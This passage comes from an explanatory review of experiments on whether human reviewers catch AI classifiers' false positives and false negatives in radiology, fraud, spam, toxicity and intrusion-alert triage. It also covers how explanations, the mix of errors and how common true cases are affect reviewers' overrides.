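In real cases, false negatives and false positives are seldom equally easy to see. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. Each time, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a label, "normal" or "abnormal", that they believed came from an AI program, though the researchers had chosen it. The label was wrong for four patients with cancer (false negatives) and eight without it (false positives). Six radiologists took part, and the researchers excluded one who had suspected the deception.

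The radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time without a label and 33.0% of the time when the label was "normal". For the eight patients without cancer, they recommended a needless scan 51.4% of the time without a label and 86.0% of the time when the label was "abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues with a similar result. Readers without computer assistance recognised 46% of a set of cancers, but a different group recognised only 21% of them when a detection program had failed to mark them.

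Accountability may explain part of this. Needless scans were less common in a session where the radiologists believed the AI's results would not stay in the patient's file than when they believed the results would be kept (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.03). Misses also fell, to 26.7%, but not significantly. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is recorded.

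In a newer and larger study, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians read 750 images with and without a program that marks each of several abnormalities as suspected or not. The physicians corrected about 30% of the program's misses and 23% or 24% of its false alarms. (The paper gives both figures for false alarms, and 30% in one sentence.) Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the program.

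The table puts these results together with those of the phishing trial described earlier.

| Reviewers | False alerts correctly rejected, without AI | With AI | Missed cases correctly caught, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 49% | 14% | 97% | 67% |
| Security analysts, phishing emails (Bono) | 52% | 46% | 83% | 54% |
| Physicians, fetal ultrasound (Morisset and colleagues) | – | 23–24% | – | 30% |
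| Lay participants, invented disease (Vicente and Matute, first of the two experiments) | – | 75% | – | 79% |

In every row, reviewers with AI corrected a larger share of the missed cases than of the false alerts. This doesn't show that missed cases are easier to catch in general. The four cancers the AI missed were evidently easy to see, since the radiologists found nearly all of them when working alone. Without AI, they also misread the images behind the eight false alarms half the time.

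Comparing reviewers with and without AI is more informative, but the two studies that allow this comparison had different results. Radiologists' accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points when the AI wrongly labeled a case "abnormal" and by about 30 when it wrongly labeled one "normal". Security analysts' accuracy fell by only six points when the AI wrongly flagged an email but by 29 when it wrongly cleared one, though the order of the emails may explain some of the 29-point drop.

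For the ultrasound physicians, only a rough comparison is possible. Working alone, they found 54% of abnormalities and correctly identified 81% of normal findings across all the images. The program's false alarms therefore seem to have shifted them further from their usual performance than its misses did. But the images that a program gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too.

How often analysts catch an error can depend more on the kind of case than on whether the error is a false positive or a false negative. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined how often the second of two radiologists corrected an AI's false positives on mammograms. These radiologists corrected 63% of the false positives for large harmless calcium deposits, 46% for tiny ones and 21% for harmless masses. This 42-point range among false positives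 is wider than the gap between false positives and false negatives in most of the studies above.

In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025), five people with engineering backgrounds checked whether a surgical navigation system had correctly aligned an X-ray with a three-dimensional scan. The paper's labels can be confusing. "Positive" evidently means an acceptable alignment, since most alignments in the data were bad and positives were the minority. A false positive is therefore a bad alignment that the AI accepted, which in a safety check is a missed case. Participants struggled to override the AI on both kinds of error. Weighted by how often each kind of case occurred, their accuracy was 71% with the AI's verdict alone and 68% with a heat map and a measure of the AI's certainty added, a difference that means very little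 with five participants. Always following the AI would have given 76%.

These experiments don't consistently show that false negatives are harder to recognise than false positives once someone is looking at the case. However, when a classifier wrongly reports that nothing is there, experts overlook things they would otherwise have seen.

### Toxic comments with highlighted words

Only some of these studies varied whether people saw an explanation. The largest experiment that did so and also reported false positives and false negatives separately is about online abuse. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited 480 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Another 108 workers had already said whether they personally found comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages toxic,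 with 54 of them rating each comment. The 480 participants guessed what share of those raters had called a comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. They earned a five-cent bonus for each correct guess.

The researchers needed many model mistakes to test whether explanations help people overturn them. Their model picks the right band for 86% of ordinary comments from this source, so they selected 96 comments on which it would be right about half the time. Toxic and harmless comments were equally represented. On these comments, the model matched the new raters' opinions only 37.5% of the time, and its guesses were more often too low than too high. The instructions warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

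The explanation highlighted in red the words and phrases the model rated as toxic. A "partial" version highlighted only the most toxic passage. A "keyword" version highlighted single words that a much simpler model associated with toxicity, regardless of context. Each participant judged 48 comments in one of six conditions, with 80 people per condition.

| What participants saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Agreed with the model | Seconds per comment |
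|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction, no highlights | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |
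| Model alone | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – | – |

Highlights without a prediction made people judge comments as less toxic. The share of judgments that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004), and the share that were too high fell from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.03). A person judging 48 comments would make about four more judgments that were too low and two fewer that were too high. Accuracy fell by three points, but the fall was not significant.

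When people already saw the prediction, adding highlights moved both kinds of error in the same directions, but by only about two points each, and neither change was significant. Seeing the prediction alone had already raised the share of low guesses by four points, perhaps because the model itself tended to guess low, though that change was not significant either.

Carton and colleagues call the two middle columns the false negative rate and the false positive rate. But in each row, these two figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of all judgments. A false negative rate is usually a share of the toxic comments alone. Guesses are also scored by band, so somebody who guesses 50–75% for a comment that 80% of raters found toxic has guessed too low, even though a moderator who removes whatever the majority finds toxic would remove the comment either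 way. The result therefore shows that people's estimates became more lenient, but not how many more toxic comments a moderator would leave up.

These totals also combine comments that the model judged correctly with those it got wrong, so they don't give override rates. The paper's closest data is a breakdown of how often people agreed with the model. With highlights, people tended to agree less with its toxic predictions and more with its harmless ones, but the effect of explanations on agreement was not significant. If the pattern is real, highlights make people more likely to dismiss flagged comments, both correctly (r_FP) and wrongly (w_TP), and less likely to flag the rest, both correctly (r_FN) and wrongly (w_TN).

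### Comments without highlights

The model's design may explain the leniency. Its designers trained it to highlight nothing in comments it classifies as harmless. It classified about half of the experiment's comments as harmless, and these had few highlights or none. A reader who has just seen insults highlighted in red may take a lack of highlights as proof that a comment is harmless. Carton and colleagues conclude that people were fairly willing to criticise the evidence they saw, but "less inclined to question a lack of evidence".

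*MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in medicine, calls a similar tendency "AI Omission Trust". It argues that the more clinicians trust a system to detect disease, the more reassured they are when it raises no alert. This reasoning is sound if the system misses very little, but it fails when clinicians don't know how much the system misses, or when it misses more in patients like the one in front of them. The paper does not test this theory in an experiment.

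Carton and colleagues also suggest another possible mechanism, in which people concentrate on the highlighted words and skim the rest, so they may overlook toxic passages that the model didn't highlight. The timings fit this, since showing a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment and adding highlights removed that delay (p = 0.03). They would also fit people passing quickly over comments with no highlights at all. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, although the tendency to agree more with harmless predictions slightly favours the first.

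The exact choice of words seems to have mattered little, since the keyword version produced almost the same errors as the full version even though it didn't necessarily reflect the model's reasoning. But the keywords weren't a pure placebo, because they still pointed to words that tend to be toxic. The researchers also hadn't chosen comments on which the two versions differed much.

A SHAP list is never blank in this way. For a missed fraud, it would show the features that lowered the score, such as a familiar device, so the analyst would see reasons to approve the payment. Those reasons could be more reassuring than a blank panel, or they could give the analyst something to dispute. Carton and colleagues' highlights marked only toxic words, so their experiment doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

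### Telling skill from leniency

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and leniency separately, so it can show whether the fraud analysts became worse at recognising fraud or only more willing to approve payments. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of harmful cases that the reviewer calls harmful, and let F, the false alarm rate, be the share of harmless cases that the reviewer calls harmful. Then

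d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.12) = −1.18. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for harmful ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' centres. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. The reviewer leans towards "harmless" when c is positive and towards "harmful" when it is negative.

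In Bono's trial, unaided security analysts recognised 82% of malicious emails and wrongly flagged 35% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ (sensitivity) of 1.30 and a c (response bias) of −0.27. The negative c means they leaned towards answering "malicious", which the trial's points system encouraged.

The fraud analysts, by contrast, leaned towards approving payments. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment with 15% fraud, analysts who saw only the score caught 49.3% of frauds and declined 12% of honest payments. The z values of these rates are −0.02 and −1.18, so d′ is 1.16 and c is 0.60. The same calculation for every condition gives the following.

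| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| With SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| With LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 0.78 | 0.92 |

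With LIME, the analysts were almost as sensitive (d′) as with the score alone but clearly more lenient (higher c). That is how accuracy could be highest with LIME even though the analysts caught fewer frauds. With SHAP and TreeInterpreter, c rose less and d′ fell by about 0.2, so leniency only partly explains those results.

Counting escalations as correct inflates d′. Treating an escalation instead as a judgment that the payment is suspicious gives a c of roughly 0.55 with the score and 0.77 with LIME, so the shift in c doesn't depend on how escalations are counted.

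Leniency isn't a fault in itself, because the best cut-off depends on how common fraud is and what each mistake costs. With 15% fraud and the merchant's assumed losses of 3 times the payment for an approved fraud and 0.8 times for a declined honest customer, the cut-off that loses the least money is

c = ln[(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.8 / 3)] / d′.

For the analysts with the score, this is 0.41 / 1.16, or about 0.36. They were already more lenient than the merchant's costs justified, and every kind of explanation moved them further from the level those costs justified. However, little money is at stake. If all payments were the same size, moving the cut-off used with LIME to its best position would reduce regret from about 9.7% to 9.2%.

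The placebos moved c in the same direction as the real explanations, and the irrelevant features moved it furthest. As with recall, the extra panel or the passage of time is a more likely cause of the shift than the content of the SHAP or LIME explanations.

The earlier fraud experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, had a similar result. Calculated from its published rates, c was 0.77 with the score and between 0.83 and 0.94 with explanations, with LIME again the highest. But this experiment also introduced explanations last, so the increase could be due to a gradual drift.

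Each experiment had only three analysts, too few to settle the question. In the later experiment, c was 0.18 higher with the three genuine explanations pooled than with the score alone (95% interval from about zero to 0.37). For SHAP, the change in d′ could be anything from a fall of 0.67 to a rise of 0.26.

### Boxes, heat maps and written reasons

A blank panel does not always reassure people. In the last session of a study by Bernstein and colleagues, a box outlined the suspicious region of an X-ray whenever the AI labeled it "abnormal". Radiologists missed 20.7% of the four cancers that the AI falsely labeled "normal", which had no box, compared with 33.0% in the comparable session without boxes (p = 0.04). They also found more of the cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Needless scans after a false "abnormal" label fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the drop was not significant.

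Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images, which left the radiologists more attention for the others. This is plausible, but five radiologists reading four images make only 20 judgments, so the improvement amounts to two or three cancers. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had already seen every image three times.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands, then a heat map of the areas that had influenced an AI, and finally the AI's diagnosis. On images with an injury or disease, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map (p = 0.015) and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Accuracy on normal images barely changed after the heat map.

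This resembles the toxicity experiment, in which highlights had their clearest effect when people saw no prediction. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the published averages give each examination equal weight. Pooling all the participants' decisions gives a drop from 58% to 55%. Rainey and colleagues report accuracy by whether the image was normal or abnormal and by whether the AI's advice was correct, but not by both together, so their figures don't show how often people caught the AI's misses or its false alarms.

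Written explanations can make people more likely to flag a finding. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written reason, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The AI always claimed that a finding was present, so agreeing with it meant making a positive judgment. Participants who saw only the written reason were also worse at catching false positives. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

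Explanations only sometimes shift people towards dismissal. Highlights that marked only toxic words made people more lenient, while a text arguing that a disease was present made them less lenient. The fraud analysts also became more lenient when they saw feature attributions, even when the attributions were meaningless.

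## How do results change with the dataset and the classifier's mix of errors?

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on each of two datasets. On dataset A, 90 of the errors are false positives and 10 are false negatives. On dataset B, the numbers are reversed. On both datasets, a reviewer who checks every case catches 70% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. The reviewer catches 63 + 4 = 67 errors on A but only 7 + 36 = 43 on B, with no change in skill.

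If an explanation makes the reviewer more willing to call cases harmless, as the highlighted words did in the toxicity experiment, the reviewer catches more false positives and fewer false negatives.

| | False positives caught (r_FP) | False negatives caught (r_FN) | Errors caught on A | Errors caught on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 70% | 40% | 67 | 43 |
| With the explanation | 80% | 30% | 75 | 35 |

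A researcher who tested only A would report that the explanation helps people catch errors, and one who tested only B would report that it does harm. If p is the share of errors that are false positives, the share the reviewer catches is

p·r_FP + (1 − p)·r_FN,

so a single pooled figure can't be carried over to a dataset with a different p. A company can even turn A into something like B without changing its model, because raising the alert threshold removes false positives and adds false negatives.

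This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same when the mix of errors changes. They may not, because people adjust to the kind of mistake they have come to expect. A few experiments with explanations are relevant, but most of the evidence comes from research on alarms without explanations.

### One design on two datasets

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran the same experiment on two datasets with 300 online workers. Half predicted whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, using the COMPAS data, named after a risk-scoring system for defendants. The other half predicted whether a person had a high income, using census data like those in the first student experiment. For each dataset, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with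 an explanation.

The explanation was an "anchor", a short rule listing facts about the person that settle the model's prediction more or less regardless of everything else. The inventors of LIME also devised anchors, which are related to feature attribution but aren't an example of it because they give no weights.

| | Reoffending | Income |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average accuracy | 69.2% | 83.9% |
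| Prediction compared with working alone | No significant difference (p > 0.75) | More accurate (p < 0.01) |
| Prediction and explanation compared with working alone | No significant difference (p > 0.75) | More accurate (p < 0.001) |
| Adding the explanation to the prediction | No significant difference (p > 0.75) | No significant difference (p = 0.28) |
| People who beat the AI, prediction only | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
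| People who beat the AI, prediction and explanation | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The paper charts the average accuracy in each of the six conditions but gives a number for only one, 63.7% for people predicting reoffending on their own. The average across all six was 65.7%. The published test statistics imply that people on the income task were about seven or eight percentage points more accurate than people on the reoffending task.

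How much the prediction helped depended on the dataset, while the explanation added no detectable benefit on either. The reoffending model could offer little help because it was only about five points more accurate than unaided people.

The best predictor of a person's accuracy was the accuracy of the AI they saw, which accounted for 28% of the variation in people's accuracy. The AI's accuracy differed by a few points even between people on the same task, because each person judged a random sample of 50 cases. Part of the correlation is surely due to people following good advice. But people and the AI both do better on easy cases, which would produce a correlation even if nobody looked at the AI's predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues could have checked for this using the people who worked alone, but they left them out of that analysis.

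People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they told the two apart better on the income task than on the reoffending task. Explanations had no significant effect on how well they did this either. A typical sample contained about eight AI errors on the income task and fifteen on the reoffending task. The paper doesn't include a count of false positives, so the difference between the datasets could reflect the number of errors, the mix of false positives and false negatives, or how easy the errors were to spot.

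### Loans, job candidates and misleading advice

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applicants. Everyone in the analysis saw a prediction, the model's confidence in it and an explanation. Some explanations showed how much each feature contributed to that prediction (using SHAP in the loan task), while others gave rules or a general description of how the model works.

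When the AI was right, its stated confidence had the largest effect, with high confidence multiplying the odds of a correct decision by 2.8 compared with low confidence. Showing feature contributions multiplied the odds by 1.46 compared with showing the rules and general descriptions (p = 0.03). Every group saw an explanation, so the analysis can't show that either kind of explanation helps more than the score alone. Any display that makes people agree with the AI more often will also look helpful on cases where the AI is right.

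The cases where the AI was wrong are therefore more informative, and in those cases explanations helped some people and hurt others. Cau and Spano looked at wrong predictions made with low confidence and divided people by "need for cognition", or how much somebody enjoys thinking hard. Feature contributions cut the share who copied the wrong answer from 28% to 11% among people low in this trait, but raised it from 17% to 24% among people high in it.

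I would be a weak finding to build on, though, since it comes from only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's table of coefficients, which implies that between 62% and 81% of people copied the wrong answer in the hiring task. The analysis combines the loan and hiring tasks, and it combines wrong approvals with wrong refusals. The loan cases were balanced between predicted approvals and predicted refusals, so it should be possible to analyze the two types of error separately.

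The harm from bad advice also varies by task. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies the same measure to an art task with non-experts and a dermatology task with professionals. Baseline accuracy on the cases with misleading advice was about 51% in both tasks. The advice lowered it by 17 points in art and 7 in dermatology. The participants differed as well as the images, so the gap can't be attributed to the dataset. In the art task, people who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests that some of them were ignoring the advice.

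### A spam filter with more or fewer mistakes

No study of intrusion, malware or phishing alerts appears to report how often analysts catch false positives and false negatives on each of several datasets. The closest experiment, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, used one dataset but two levels of model accuracy. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) asked 200 online workers to judge 80 emails, half of them spam, from features such as whether the email contained a link or implied urgency.

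Everyone saw the model's classification of every email, either with no explanation or with the SHAP importance of three or seven features, shown as a graph or a table. One group's model was right half the time, with 20 false alarms and 20 missed spam emails. The other group's model was right 88% of the time and made five errors of each kind.

Explanations had no overall effect on accuracy. People with the better model were more accurate overall and significantly better at rejecting its false alarms, even though these were rare. This is surprising because people usually overlook rare errors. Stites and colleagues suggest that a mostly accurate model may have helped people learn what a false alarm looks like.

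The result was the opposite for spam that the model classified as harmless. People were more likely to agree with the model when the display showed more features, especially in the group with the better model. This is the most direct evidence that feature attributions can make false negatives harder to catch, and that the effect depends on how good the classifier is.

The researchers created the errors artificially, which complicates the result. They took emails that the model had classified correctly, reversed the label, and left the features and their importance values unchanged. A spam email marked "not spam" therefore came with the features that had led the model to call it spam. People doubted the label less when they saw seven of these features than when they saw three, although seven should have given them more reason to doubt it. Perhaps they took a longer list as a sign of thorough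 analysis. With a real false negative, the explanation would support the model's wrong answer, so the effect could be stronger.

The participants could have done better by checking whether the sender's name matched the address. It matched in all of the harmless emails but in only 20% of the spam, so anyone who flagged every mismatch would have been right on 72 of the 80 emails, slightly more than the better model. However, the participants were members of the public, and each person with the better model saw only one spam email that the model had missed in each display format.

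There is less evidence from working analysts. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2021) deployed explanation tools in a live security operation and found that the tools raised trust, but analysts made little use of them and became no more accurate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners on alert triage, but leaves the experiment to future work.

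The Sandia experiment varied how many errors the model made but kept false alarms and misses equally common. No experiment appears to have varied the ratio of false alarms to misses while showing people feature attributions, so the effect of that ratio can only be estimated from how people respond to alarms without explanations.

### Alarms that err in one direction

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. "Compliance" means acting when the alarm sounds, and "reliance" means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance.

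Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no help with the gauge, some had a perfect alarm, and the rest had an alarm that was right on 48 of 80 trials. Its 32 errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another. The students knew which kind to expect. The override rates below are converted from the published agreement rates.

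| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm's errors that people corrected | 65% of false alarms | 95% of misses |
| True alarms wrongly dismissed (w_TP) | 7% | 0% |
| Correct silences wrongly overruled (w_TN) | 8% | 18% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The alarms were equally accurate, but the students made about 15 wrong decisions in 80 trials when the alarm's errors were false alarms and about 9 when they were misses. Students with no alarm (d′ = 3.03) did significantly better than those whose alarm was prone to false alarms.

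This result is a reason for caution about the example of datasets A and B, which kept the reviewer's rates fixed. Here, people who expected misses looked for them and found nearly all of them, but also reported more failures that weren't there. A fraud analyst can't adapt this way if the system never shows the payments it has passed.

### Can the two effects be separated?

Misses affected the students as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to a true alarm as fast as students with a perfect one (0.37 against 0.41 seconds). False alarms had a wider effect than the distinction predicts. They slowed responses to alarms, as expected, but they also made the students worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students were checking the gauge unnecessarily during those silences.

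The students worked in groups of eight or fewer, and each imperfect alarm made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), used alarms that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. In the other two, green cues were right 90% of the time and the reliability of red cues varied.

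The researchers measured trust by how far a cue moved the criterion c away from its position without cues:

compliance = c(no cues) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cues).

Making red cues less reliable changed how people treated green ones (p = 0.004). When a quarter of the red cues were false alarms, people stopped using green cues altogether, although nine in ten of the green cues were still correct. Making green cues less reliable had no detectable effect on how people treated red ones.

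One explanation for this asymmetry, that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, doesn't fit this experiment very well, because the students saw a cue on every trial and learned straight away whether it had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so that any doubt about a system makes them stop trusting it when it raises no alarm. With 15 people in each group, the lack of an effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the effect on reliance.

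The two effects are therefore distinct but only partly separable. A classifier with many false positives may lead reviewers to doubt everything it reports, including its negative results. Where reviewers see every case, as radiologists do, that doubt slows them down but could help them catch cases the classifier missed. A feature attribution might limit this doubt if it let reviewers see which alarms were poorly founded, since they could then distrust those alarms and not the whole system. This is conjecture, because neither experiment showed participants any explanations.

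### When true cases are rare

The share of cases that are harmful also affects reviewers. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

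The effect also appears in experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This slow pace kept cancers at about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

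| | Cancers about 1% of cases | Cancers 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The lower two rows follow from the upper two. The criterion moved clearly towards "harmless" when cancers were rare, as Evans and colleagues expected from earlier work. Sensitivity also seems to have fallen, but the difference in false positives was not significant and there were only 50 cancers, so the split between the change in criterion and the change in sensitivity is approximate. The cancers were visible enough, since all six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the fifteen that the clinic had missed. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancers were, though it's hard to see why radiologists would take less care with patients they believed were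 real.

The evidence from security work is patchier. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people became worse at catching malicious emails as these became rarer. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) simulated an alarmed fence and varied how many of 1,000 alarm videos showed an intruder. It had only 12 participants and the intruders proved too easy to spot, but the bias towards "no threat" still followed the expected pattern. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026) reviews attempts to reduce the effect and calls it particularly stubborn.

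### False alarm rates in intrusion detection

Alert queues are a special case because analysts see only the cases the classifier flagged, which include a higher share of harmful ones. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how much the remaining false alarms matter. They recruited 52 people at an American university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and used alarms that Roden and Layman released in 2020. Each alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. The cause might be a stolen password or an employee using a virtual private network.

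Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 alarms. They had a written guide but no explanations of individual alarms. False alarms made up 50% of one group's alarms and 86% of the other's.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, average | 78% | 69% |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
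| All decisions correct, average | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, average | 14.0 min | 19.3 min |

The main result is a fall in precision from 80% to 33%, but precision falls automatically when there are more false alarms to escalate by mistake. Layman and Roden conclude that a detector with fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate, yet the averages in the table imply that participants correctly dismissed 72% of false alarms in the first group and 77% in the second. If the second group had behaved exactly like the first, it would have escalated 5.5 of its 7 true alarms and 12 of its 43 false ones, for a precision of 31%, close to the actual 33%.

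The extra false alarms therefore did not make people worse at recognising a false alarm, but they did slow people down by about six seconds per alarm. They may also have made people slightly more likely to dismiss alarms, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, since mean w_TP rose from 22% to 31%. That difference was not significant (p = 0.098), the median fell, and the second group saw only seven true alarms, which may have been harder than the first group's 25. Layman and Roden point out that Sawyer and Hancock found their effect only when 99% of cases were harmless, so 86% may not be extreme enough to produce it.

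The mix of true and false alarms people train on may affect how well they judge later ones. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which two groups trained on different mixes and were then tested on the same set. The group trained with 52% true alarms caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the group trained with 12% true alarms.

Planning models tend to omit these effects. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a security team whose analysts recognise 90% of true alerts regardless of how many false ones they see. When they review every alert, the chance of a false alarm reaching the next stage falls from 14.3% to 0.7%, which implies that they dismiss 95% of false alerts, and detection falls from 98.4% to 88.5%. If they instead performed at the average rates of Layman and Roden's group that saw 86% false alarms, the chance of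 a false alarm reaching the next stage would fall only to about 3.3%, and detection would drop to 68%. Those participants were novices, and professionals would probably do better, but the simulation's assumptions about analysts still look optimistic.

Experiments on explanations have mostly used samples in which harmful cases are far more common than in analysts' real work, although the second fraud experiment kept the review band's real rate of 15%. We don't know whether a feature attribution would offset the low-prevalence effect or add to it. A list of suspicious features might stop an analyst from dismissing a rare real attack. But if attributions make people more lenient, as they may have done with the fraud analysts, they would lead them to miss more attacks, as rarity does, and a test with equal numbers of true and false alerts would understate the harm.

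## Why do explanations seldom lead to correct overrides?

Most of the experiments with feature attributions found no clear gain in accuracy over a score or prediction alone. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which is right. Showing the same numbers more clearly might be enough if people barely read explanations, but it would achieve little if they read them and don't know enough to dispute them.

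### Do people read the explanation?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Their analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. They looked at each student's data, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

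People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

The hidden instruction probably makes people look more careless than they were. It was in the easiest case, where everyone who saw the case had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Someone whose opinion the AI has just confirmed has little reason to read further, and stopping there is a sensible way to save time. But it means that reviewers are least likely to read the explanation when they and the classifier have made the same mistake, even though the explanation is then the only thing on the screen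 that might expose it.

Reading for longer did not obviously help either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably take longer, so this doesn't show that reading for longer lowers accuracy. Bar charts and text held people's attention three to four times as long as a bare suggestion. Compared with a bare suggestion, bar charts also multiplied the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them by 4.9, and text by 6.5, though both confidence intervals run from below 2 to above 20.

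Overall, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and 34% of the time when the AI was wrong and they had been right, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among people with no AI experience who saw the text explanation, however, the two rates were nearly equal, at 77% and 73%. People with AI experience did better with the same text, at 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues compared these subgroups only descriptively, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the results give little reason to think that making people read explanations would be enough.

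### Knowing something the model doesn't

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to talk through their decisions. Participants who have to do this can't easily skip the explanation. Half predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000, and half read an online biography and picked the person's profession from five options.

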